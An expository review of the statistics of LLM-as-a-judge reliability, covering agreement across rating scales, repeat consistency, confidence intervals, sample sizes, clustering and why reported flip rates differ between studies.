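The prompt may explain the low agreement with the agree/disagree labels. It contains an instruction to rate a response for harmlessness but no statement to agree with, so a weak model might take "Strongly Agree" as agreement with the response itself. Agreement between numeric scales also depends on how scores are converted. A 4 out of 5 becomes 8 out of 10 by doubling but 7.75 by stretching 1–5 onto 1–10, so even a perfectly consistent judge that gives whole numbers could lose some agreement.

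Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid the conversion problem in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* by starting every scale at zero and allowing fractions. They had six judges score 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then mapped the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and calculated the absolute-agreement ICC. Agreement between scales was high on sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices. It dropped substantially on the open-ended answers in MT-Bench and the summaries in SummEval, especially for weaker judges. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the drop may again be noise.

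Li, Zhao and colleagues chose ICC because Pearson's $r$ does not reflect changes in calibration. They criticize Lee and colleagues for using Pearson between scales, but Lee and colleagues used alpha for that comparison and Pearson only to compare judges with GPT-4.

### Repeated ratings

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how well three open models reproduce their own judgments. Each model judged three benchmarks three times, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0.6. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha over the three runs for the two benchmarks that use labels.

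| Judge | SummaC (is the summary consistent with its source?) | MT-Bench (A, B or tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

All six values are below 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases.

The third benchmark, SummEval, asks for ratings from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their ratings well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges did so poorly for fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier used the ordinal form of alpha, in which the penalty for a disagreement is

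$$\delta(c,k) = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times that score $g$ occurs and $c$ is the lower of the two scores. Moving from 4 to 5 therefore costs more when most ratings are 4 or 5 than when few are. Alpha also falls when the texts differ little, so the low values for fluency may partly reflect summaries that are nearly all fluent. The mean absolute shift between runs would help to settle this.

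Haldar and Hockenmaier give only thin evidence for their conclusion that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate. On SummaC, Qwen's accuracy was 79.2% without sampling and averaged 79.4% over single runs with sampling, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points. The differences for the other two judges were also no larger than one standard deviation. A majority vote over three runs gave a clearer gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points.

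Other judges repeat their scores much more closely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times at temperature zero and reports a consistency ICC of 0.977, with 94% of scores identical in all three runs. The 94% figure is useful because a consistency ICC would not reveal a uniform shift between runs. Haiku also repeated nearly all its coherence ratings in JudgeSense, but rewording the instruction changed about a fifth of them.

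A repeatable score may also carry little information. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar used the judge's score for a summary to calculate a range of scores that would contain the true rating with a chosen probability. For relevance, the range averaged about 3.0 of the five possible scores. For fluency and factual consistency, it averaged about 4.9, so the judge's score ruled out almost nothing.

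### From single texts to whole systems

Developers often care less about individual scores than about which system is better. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) points out that even a judge whose scores have a low correlation with human ratings can support confident comparisons between systems, although trusting any single score requires a very high correlation. Comparisons between systems are more reliable because averaging over many texts reduces noise. Suppose that stable differences between systems account for 9% of the variance in scores, stable differences between texts for 31%, and noise for 60%. Two runs then have a correlation of 0.40 on individual texts. If each system's average covers 100 texts, the noise variance in that average shrinks by a factor of 100, and the correlation between system averages is 0.94.

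*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* measured both levels when it compared five judges with human votes on nine systems. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so the number of reversed pairs is $18(1 - \tau_b)$. The same formula applies to rankings before and after a prompt change.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Verdicts consistent after a swap | Tau-b with human ranking | Pairs reversed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
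| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 85.8% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 83.0% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 87.6% | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 89.4% | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 78.5% | 0.167 | 15 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite ranked the systems in almost the same order as the voters did, despite low agreement with them on single comparisons. Opus was the most consistent after a swap, but its preferences differed from the voters', and it put three times as many pairs in the opposite order from them as Haiku and Flash-Lite did.

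Averaging scores does not remove an effect that favours one system. Suppose system A averages 4.0 and system B 3.9, and individual scores within each system have a standard deviation of 1. A new instruction that lowers every score for A by 0.2 would put B ahead, but the correlation between original and changed scores would still be 0.995. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a similar pattern in six judges on four datasets. Changing the order of the score options in the rubric altered the rankings and the top choice even where the average correlation with human scores stayed about the same.

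## Confidence intervals and sample sizes

The flip rate of 0.25 in the example comes from 200 questions, and another 200 of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty. If many testers repeated the test with new questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks rarely reported error bars. It showed how to calculate them with the central limit theorem (CLT), which treats the error in an average as bell-shaped. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that this method usually makes error bars far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Many consistency tests are that small, and the problem is worse for rates close to zero, such as the flip rate of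 a good judge.

### The interval for a flip rate

The textbook interval for a flip rate $\hat p$ on $n$ items is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. In the example it runs from 0.190 to 0.310, which is reasonable. But for 2 flips in 50 items it runs from −0.014 to 0.094, and a flip rate cannot be negative.

The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. It contains every possible true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible rate instead of the observed one. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

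$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% Wilson interval is 0.195 to 0.314 for the example, and 0.011 to 0.135 for 2 flips in 50. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares interval methods on simulated data and on small samples of real benchmark results, and recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate when there are fewer than 100 items.

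If no verdict changes, the textbook interval shrinks to zero, as if the judge could never flip. The probability that a judge with a true flip rate $u$ shows no flips in $n$ items is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $u$ gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$. After 200 items without a flip, the true rate could still be 1.5%. A tester needs 299 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip from a judge that flips 1% of the time.

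### The interval for direction, and McNemar's test

Preference fairness (PF), the recency flip rate minus the primacy flip rate, is an average over items. Each recency flip counts as 1, each primacy flip as −1 and each stable item as 0. If $F$ is the flip rate, the standard error is therefore

$$SE(PF) = \sqrt{\frac{F - PF^2}{n}}.$$

In the example, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.25 - 0.01)/200} = 0.035$, so the interval around −0.10 is −0.168 to −0.032. For small samples, Arawjo recommends a version by Bonett and Price, which adds one flip in each direction and two items to the total before applying the same formula. In the example, it gives almost the same interval, −0.168 to −0.030.

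McNemar's test asks whether the flips favour one position more than chance would explain. It ignores the stable items. If position made no difference to the direction of the flips, each one would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $p$ primacy flips and $r$ recency flips, the statistic is

$$\frac{(p - r)^2}{p + r} = \frac{(35-15)^2}{50} = 8.0.$$

A statistic this large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). With few flips, the tester can calculate the probability directly from the coin-toss model. This exact test gives 0.0066 here. The mid-p version, which Arawjo uses for small samples, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.0046. Under the exact test, a judge with five flips or fewer cannot show a significant lean, because even five flips in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06.

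In a paraphrase test, McNemar's test compares how often the judge answers YES to each wording. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this comparison, so McNemar's test cannot replace the flip rate.

### Bootstrap intervals for kappa and correlations

Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, has a large-sample formula for its standard error. In the example, where kappa is 0.494, this formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.61. For a Pearson correlation of 0.90 on 200 texts, the standard formula gives an interval of 0.87 to 0.92, but it assumes normally distributed scores, and a judge's scores on a 1-to-5 scale are not normally distributed.

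The bootstrap needs no such assumption. The tester draws 200 items at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recalculates the coefficient on the new set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. The same procedure works for Spearman's $\rho$, Kendall's tau-b, Lin's coefficient and the intraclass correlation. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap to the formulas for kappa and the phi coefficient.

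Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. In his simulations, these intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting, and for paired yes/no data, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage even at 100 items. The simulations covered only averages and differences between averages, so they do not directly contradict the advice on kappa, but there is little reason to expect bootstrap intervals to be more accurate for a more complicated statistic like kappa.

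A bootstrap can also fail on a larger sample if the informative items are rare. In an earlier example, a judge said YES twice to 199 items and NO twice to the remaining one, which made kappa 1. About 37% of bootstrap samples would miss that one item, leaving kappa undefined, and the rest would give exactly 1. Software that drops the undefined results would report an interval from 1 to 1 that depends entirely on one item.

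### How many items a test needs

To estimate a flip rate $p$ to within a margin $E$, a tester needs about $1.96^2\,p(1-p)/E^2$ items.

| True flip rate | Items for ±5 points | Items for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 288 | 1,801 |
| 0.10 | 138 | 864 |

A low flip rate takes fewer items to measure than a moderate one when the margin of error is fixed in percentage points, but more when the margin is a fixed fraction of the rate. An error of 5 points is a fifth of a rate of 0.25 and half of a rate of 0.10. Measuring to within a fifth of the rate takes 288 items at 0.25 and 864 at 0.10.

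Comparing two judges takes more items. Suppose that one flips on 25% of items and the other on 20%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of a significant result. If each judge sees its own set of items, the number per judge is

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

If both judges see the same items, the number depends on $d$, the share of items that flip for exactly one of them:

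$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,d - (p_1 - p_2)^2\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

With $d = 0.15$, the test needs about 460 items. In that case 10% of items flip only for the first judge, 5% only for the second, and 15% for both. The test needs fewer items because the judges tend to flip on the same close comparisons. If their flips were unrelated, 35% of items would flip for exactly one judge, and the test would again need about 1,090.

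The second formula also works for PF, with the flip rate in place of $d$ and PF in place of the difference. Detecting a PF of 0.10 in a judge with a flip rate of 0.25 takes about 190 items, so the example is just large enough. Detecting a PF of 0.05 at the same flip rate would take about 780.

When the number of items is already fixed, a tester can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a test would have an 80% chance of finding. It equals 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Bellibatlu and colleagues report it for each of the 87 combinations of judge and task that met their criterion for a readable repeat baseline. In 36 of them, the measured loss of agreement was smaller than the minimum detectable effect. These included 13 of the 20 preference results and 13 of the 24 relevance results, but none of the coherence results, where losses were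 large.

An estimate below its own minimum detectable effect can still be statistically significant, so Bellibatlu and colleagues are too harsh in calling such results uninformative. Such an estimate is less than 2.80 standard errors from zero, so the comparison amounts to a significance test with a threshold of p = 0.005. In the paper's own exploratory analysis, 68 of the 87 losses were significant, which means that at least 17 of the 36 "uninformative" results were too. On factuality, for example, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.016, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.032, which excludes zero even though the minimum detectable effect was about 0.02. The minimum detectable effect is useful for planning a test, but the interval is more informative once the results are in.

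Papers also define detectability differently. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies how many items and judges a benchmark needs, defines its minimum detectable difference as 1.96 standard errors of the difference, so a test would miss a true difference of that size half the time.

### What counts as independent

All the calculations so far treat each item as one independent observation. The 400 verdicts in the example are not independent, because they form 200 pairs, one per question, and the two verdicts on a question usually favour the same answer. Over both orders, answer X wins 57.5% of the verdicts. The error margin is 5.9 points if each question counts once. Treating all 400 verdicts as independent gives 4.8 points, which is too small.

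Treating the 400 verdicts as independent has the opposite effect on the first slot's share of wins, making the margin of error too wide. The share is 55%, with a naive margin of 4.9 points and a correct margin of 3.4. The first slot wins once and loses once on every stable item, so its total varies less than it would across 400 independent verdicts.

Several paraphrases of the same item also form a cluster, a group of observations that are not independent. If each item has $m$ paraphrases and the flips within an item have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is larger than for independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

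$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If a test uses five paraphrases of each of 200 items, and flips on the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 1,000 comparisons then carry as much information as about 333 independent ones. At a flip rate of 0.25, an item that flips under one paraphrase has a 62.5% chance of flipping under another. Some correlation is almost inevitable when testers compare every paraphrase with the same original verdict, since an unusual original verdict makes all five paraphrases look like flips. Using more paraphrases per item adds little, as ten give the equivalent of 364 independent comparisons, and no number can give more than 200/0.5 = 400.

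A bootstrap correctly accounts for correlation between decisions on the same item if it resamples whole items, keeping both orders, all the paraphrases and all the repeats of each item together. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that resampling individual decisions understates the uncertainty when decisions on the same item are correlated. Bellibatlu and colleagues resample whole items 2,000 times. For example, their interval for Claude Haiku 4.5's loss of 0.044 on factuality is 0.020 to 0.072.

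Items can themselves belong to larger clusters. The 250 relevance items in JudgeSense come from 50 search topics, the 250 coherence items from 92 documents, the 250 factuality items from 125 source records, and the 130 preference items from 68 questions. If flips on items from the same topic had a correlation of 0.2, the 250 relevance items would provide as much information as about 139 independent items. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the effect of this clustering by resampling whole source records instead of items. No interval for a task's average loss widened by more than 0.002, so the clustering seems to matter little in JudgeSense.

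A score can be much less precise when many test items come from few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined this using maths problems generated from templates, with a language model solving them rather than judging. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

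Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%, still short of 95%, because ten templates are too few to give a good estimate of how much templates vary. In a similar test on coding tasks from a single software repository, resampling repositories failed every time, since there was only one to draw. Qiu got better coverage, between 93% and 98% in the clustered tests, by estimating the correlation from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. A tester with several paraphrases or several items per source could do the same with data from an earlier judge, although the correlation may differ between judges.

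### New items, new wordings and new judges

An interval covers only the kinds of variation that the tester treats as random. For example, the AI 800-3 report from NIST, the US standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The interval from 0.195 to 0.314 is of the second type and describes how often this judge would flip on new questions like the 200 in the test.

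Whether a confidence interval accounts for the choice of items can decide whether a result is significant. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how much two judges' verdicts varied across six wordings on 50 items, with four calls for each combination of wording and answer order. A simple calculation gave Qwen3.6 a higher sensitivity to wording than Gemma-3 (0.025 against 0.019), but with only four calls, random variation inflates these scores. Correcting for this reversed the order, with 0.005 for Qwen3.6 and 0.018 for Gemma-3. The interval for the difference was −0.021 to −0.004 when it accounted only for the randomness of the calls. When it also accounted for the choice of items, it was −0.026 to 0.0005, which includes zero. The reversal is therefore well supported for those 50 items but slightly less certain for new ones.

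A test must sample several wordings for its results to generalise to new ones. JudgeSense uses five fixed instruction templates per task, and Bellibatlu and colleagues state that their intervals apply only to those templates. Suppose a judge's flip rate averages 0.25 over all reasonable paraphrases, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between paraphrases. Testing one paraphrase on 200 items estimates that average with a standard error of 0.050. Increasing the sample to 2,000 items lowers the standard error only to 0.041, because every item uses the same paraphrase. Testing five paraphrases on the original 200 items, with results correlated at 0.5 as before, lowers it to 0.030 and takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 2,000.

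Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for an average score over $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats. Leaving out the interactions, it is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVMR}.$$

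An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for error that shrinks as the number of items, $N$, grows. With more items, it narrows around the result for one particular wording and judge, which may be far from the average over all wordings and judges. In Messing's tests on Chatbot Arena data, the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals therefore fell as the sample grew.

JudgeSense shows how much wider an interval becomes when it has to cover new judges. The middle column below gives the intervals from resampling source records, which keep the same 25 judges. The last column treats the judges as a sample, and follows from the published averages and standard errors. (The two analyses have slightly different averages.)

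| Task | Loss of agreement, same judges | Loss of agreement, new judges |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.167 to 0.191 | 0.114 to 0.248 |
| Factuality | 0.049 to 0.067 | 0.029 to 0.085 |
| Preference | 0.040 to 0.066 | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Relevance | 0.030 to 0.046 | 0.010 to 0.058 |

The 25 judges come from only eight vendors, and seven of them are Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treat each vendor as a cluster. This makes the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large as they would be if the judges were independent. Without clustering, the loss would significantly exceed the 0.02 threshold on all four tasks, but with it, the loss does so only on coherence and factuality. Preference comes close, with a p-value of 0.042, but is not significant after correction for testing four tasks.

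Without such caution, an earlier version of the study overgeneralized from three judges, all from Anthropic. It concluded that a judge's stability depended more on the task than on which model did the judging. The researchers withdrew that claim after tests with 25 judges showed that the two mattered about equally. Even clustering by vendor may not be enough. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli, who found that the errors of nine judges from seven model families were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

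Adding items to a benchmark cannot make up for having too few judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that a judge's bias toward particular systems stays the same size however many items the benchmark has. Messing found that differences between judges were the largest source of uncertainty in a safety benchmark. Overall differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but that figure measures how far wording moves the average score, so a paraphrase that flips many verdicts in both directions would barely affect it.

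### Repeats or new items

A tester with a fixed budget must choose between sending the same prompts again and adding new items. For an average such as a win rate, new items are the better use of a call. If the result varies between items with variance $\sigma^2_I$ and between repeats with variance $\sigma^2_R$, then $B$ calls spread over items with $R$ repeats each give

$$\text{variance} = \frac{R\,\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_R}{B},$$

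which is lowest at $R = 1$. Messing tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Making three calls per question gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on new questions first and then, once those ran out, on new wordings.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues for repeats. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models would need to differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignored that both answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4. The two findings are compatible because HumanEval has no more problems to add, which leaves repeats as one of the few ways to reduce the error. Comparing models on the same problems also cancels much of the variation between items, which makes $\sigma^2_I$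 small and repeats less wasteful.

A consistency test needs at least two calls for each version of an item to calculate the excess flip rate. Beyond that, repeating a few items many times is a poor way to estimate a rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, by Abel Yagubyan, repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times per judge. For GPT-4o-mini, an average of 13.3% of trials differed from the majority verdict, with a confidence interval of 7.7% to 19.4%. The interval was wide because 29 questions are a small sample, however precisely each one is measured. The same 1,450 calls could have covered 725 questions twice each. If the two runs had disagreed on about 20% of those questions, the margin of error would have been 3 points.

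Repeats are more useful when the tester needs a reliable verdict on each item. Yagubyan calculated how often a majority vote over a few trials matches the majority over all 50. One trial matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about 3 trials, and reaching 95% took 11. If every question had the same 13.6% share of minority verdicts (the average over both judges), 3 trials would have reached 95%. It took 11 because the minority verdicts were concentrated in about half of the questions. On the 14 steadier questions, 3 trials were enough for 95%. On the other 15, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 did not reach 95%.

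The table shows why. It gives the probability that a majority vote returns the judge's usual verdict, for two possible verdicts and independent trials.

| Share of minority verdicts | 1 trial | 3 trials | 11 trials | 51 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

If the judge's less frequent verdict on a question still appears in 40% of trials, the judge has almost no preference, and recording a tie may be more sensible than running 50 trials to find a winner.

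These trial counts will not suit every test. Yagubyan randomized the answer order between trials, so position bias probably caused some of the variation. A tester who always runs both orders could need fewer trials. The curve also comes from judges run at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the paper uses the same curve to recommend at least 10 trials at temperature 0.

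Since most of the noise comes from a minority of items, giving every item the same number of repeats wastes calls. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes adaptive methods that send more calls to the items whose scores vary most, to minimize the largest error on any item. A tester who also uses those calls for a repeat baseline must calculate the disagreement on each item and then average over items. Pooling all the calls would give the noisiest items the most weight and make the judge look less stable than it is.

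## Why figures from different studies often cannot be compared

In tests by Shi and colleagues, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B had a position consistency of 0.80 on MT-Bench, or a flip rate of about 20%. *Reliability without Validity* reports a flip rate of 7.7% for the same model on MT-Bench. Sampling error does not explain the gap. Each study used about 2,400 pairs of answers, so the margins of error would be 1.6 and 1.1 percentage points if the pairs were independent. Even intervals three times as wide would not overlap.

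The ± 0.16 in the first paper's figure of 0.80 ± 0.16 appears to be the spread between tasks and answering models, not a margin of error. Reading it as a margin of error could make the two results look compatible.

| | Study with a 20% flip rate | Study with a 7.7% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | Each of 30 models against Vicuna-13B | Pairs that human experts had also judged |
| Tie option | Unclear | Yes |
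| Temperature | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt | MT-Bench's own, which asks for reasons | One pairwise template for all judges |
| Averaging | Over tasks and answering models | Over items |

Each of the 30 models answered ten questions in each of eight tasks, so all groups are the same size, and averaging over groups gives the same result as averaging over pairs.

The difference in temperature explains roughly 3 of the 12 points in the gap. At temperature 1, Llama's repetition stability of 0.96 implies that two runs of the same prompt disagreed on about 8% of pairs, if the judge had two options. At temperature 0, its test-retest reliability of 0.954 implies disagreement on about 4.6%.

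Readers cannot work out how ties affected the results. Shi and colleagues describe MT-Bench as a two-option test in their main text and a three-option test in an appendix. The appendix may be more accurate, because it reports that the GPT-4 models agreed with one another on over 70% of MT-Bench verdicts with ties included and over 85% without them, and those figures would be identical if no judge could declare a tie. Even if the judges had a tie option, a reader could not tell how much of Llama's 20% consists of full reversals and how much consists of moves to or from a tie.

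The remaining possible causes are the prompt and the choice of pairs. Prompts can have a large effect. In Yorke's tests, a setup that asked only for a verdict more than doubled the share of ties. The choice of pairs probably matters too. Many of Vicuna-13B's 30 opponents were models of similar size, such as Koala-13B and Alpaca-13B, so the test may contain many close comparisons. Neither paper varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the remaining 9 points cannot be divided between the prompt and the pairs.

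GPT-4o is the only other judge in both papers, and the comparison is even less informative. *Reliability without Validity* gives no flip rate for it, only a position bias of 0.045, slightly below Llama's 0.057. Shi and colleagues found the opposite order, with a preference fairness (PF) of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.05 for Llama. The disagreement could be real or could result from how the position-bias measure counts ties.

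Bellibatlu and colleagues measured a third figure for Llama, an agreement of 0.965 on 130 pairs from MT-Bench. This is a Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS), which measures consistency under changes in wording rather than answer order. Someone searching for Llama's consistency on MT-Bench could therefore find 0.80, 0.923 and 0.965, all correctly reported.

### Easy pairs and close pairs

A flip rate depends heavily on the mix of easy and close pairs. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 2% of easy pairs and 40% of close ones. Its flip rate is 7.7% if 15% of the pairs are close, and 20% if 47% are.

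Real benchmarks contain such a mix. In more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons that Shi and colleagues used, at least 12 of 15 judges gave the same verdict. In fewer than 2%, eight or more judges disagreed with the most common verdict.

The same researchers used regression to find what predicts position consistency (PC). On MT-Bench, the unexplained variation (the residual sum of squares) rose by 15.6 when they left out the quality gap between the answers, by 15.4 when they left out the judge's identity, and by 1.5 when they left out the type of task. Taken at face value, the choice of answers affects PC as much as the choice of judge does. The figure for the quality gap is probably too high, because the researchers calculated the gap from the same verdicts as PC. On DevBench, the judge mattered far more than the gap (84.8 against 13.1), and the judges in that analysis ranged in PC from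 0.23 to 0.89.

*Reliability without Validity* tested the same judges on two benchmarks. The median flip rate rose from about 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. The change varied greatly between judges.

| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 3.0 |
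| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.9 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.6 |

The paper's text mentions only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as improving on JudgeBench, but its results show that GPT-5.4 and Minimax M2.7 did too. Llama had the sixth-lowest flip rate of 17 judges on MT-Bench and the third-highest on JudgeBench. The ratio between a judge's flip rates on the two benchmarks ranges from 0.6 to 3.3, so no single multiplier converts one rate into the other. For the same reason, readers cannot use a judge that appears in two studies to convert one study's figures into the other's.

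One likely explanation is that difficulty depends on the judge. Choosing between two JudgeBench answers is easy for a judge that can solve the question, but harder for one that can't, because both answers look plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct answer about 96% of the time, while Llama did so 66% of the time. Across the 17 judges, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate on JudgeBench is −0.89. Some of this correlation is automatic, since a verdict that reverses after a swap must be wrong in one of the two orders.

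Near-identical answers are hard for every judge. In *LLMAdBench*, even the most stable judge changed about 24% of its verdicts on pairs that differed only in the placement of an advertisement. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of those judges, so its flip rate is 2.2%, 3.8% or at least 24%, depending on the items.

Differences between studies make claims about progress risky. *Reliability without Validity* quotes flip rates of 25% to 50% from earlier research, while the rates for its own judges range from 3.5% to 18.9% on MT-Bench. Newer models may well be more stable, but Llama's two figures show that a 12-point gap can arise without a change of model. Comparing studies can also make a newer model look less stable than an older one. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Claude Opus 5.5 changed 10.6% of its verdicts after a swap, nearly three times the rate of the older Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench.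 But Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a higher flip rate in that study than on MT-Bench (17.0% against 12.3%), so the newer Opus may not be less stable.

### Settings that change the judge

Temperature matters more for some judges than it did for Llama. *Reliability without Validity* cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. That much noise alone would produce a flip rate of about 30%.

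Many recent models can reason at length before answering. *Reliability without Validity* restricted this reasoning, partly to keep the judges comparable and partly because long reasoning could use up the space for the verdict. The paper warns that results could differ with reasoning turned on, so a developer who leaves it on cannot assume that the 11.4% flip rate for GPT-5.4 applies.

The restriction on reasoning also varied between judges. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning effort set to none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up to 128 tokens (word fragments). The paper's text includes Minimax M2.7 among the judges with suppressed reasoning, but its list of settings shows no suppression for that model. Some of the differences between judges in this study may therefore come from their settings.

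The same model name can refer to different versions of a model. Shi and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024, while *Reliability without Validity* used the name "gpt-4o", which a provider can point to a newer version. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran judges through an agent harness, the harness mapped two Claude model names to later generations than the ones in their direct test, so they could compare the two routes only for Claude Haiku. That comparison showed that the software around a judge can change the measured effect of wording.

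Testers cannot always choose a judge's temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 did not accept an explicit temperature, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ran it at the provider's default and the other 24 judges at zero.

Rules for handling unusable outputs can have an even larger effect. Shi and colleagues exclude these outputs from PC. Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude refusals but count an output in the wrong format as a disagreement, reasoning that the judge did finish its response. Under that rule, Claude Sonnet's JSS on the relevance task was 0.584, compared with 0.964 for Claude Opus 4.7. Sonnet refused 24.7% of its calls and returned 22.4% in the wrong format. Much of its apparent sensitivity to wording is therefore a failure to follow the output format, and excluding those outputs would have raised its score considerably.

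### Rewordings that change the meaning

Two studies can use the same items and settings and still report different figures because one of them contains faulty tests. Swaps are hard to get wrong, since a program only has to exchange two blocks of text. But a paraphrase can change the meaning of the text, and a test generated by a language model may be based on a wrong assumption about how the judge should respond.

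Ludwick and Hsiao divide the validity of a generated test into three conditions. The planned change and its expected effect must suit the scoring criterion, the generated text must make that change, and the expected effect must hold for that particular text. For example, adding relevant detail to a summary should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage. The probability that a test is valid is the product of three terms:

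$$P(\text{valid}) = P(A)\,P(Z \mid A)\,P(I \mid A, Z),$$

where $A$, $Z$ and $I$ stand for the three conditions in that order.

| Test generator | Change suits the criterion | Text makes the change | Expected effect holds | Valid overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANE | 0.812 | 0.708 | 0.987 | 0.568 |
| *Judge Reliability Harness* | 0.714 | 0.860 | 0.986 | 0.606 |

With human review turned off, about four in ten candidate tests were therefore invalid under either system. Ludwick and Hsiao used a panel of GPT-5.2 verdicts to decide which tests were valid, so the true shares could be somewhat different. They removed the invalid tests before scoring any judge. Suppose another tester kept them, and a judge failed 10% of valid tests and 50% of invalid ones. With 60.6% of the tests valid, the measured failure rate would be 26%, mostly because of the invalid tests.

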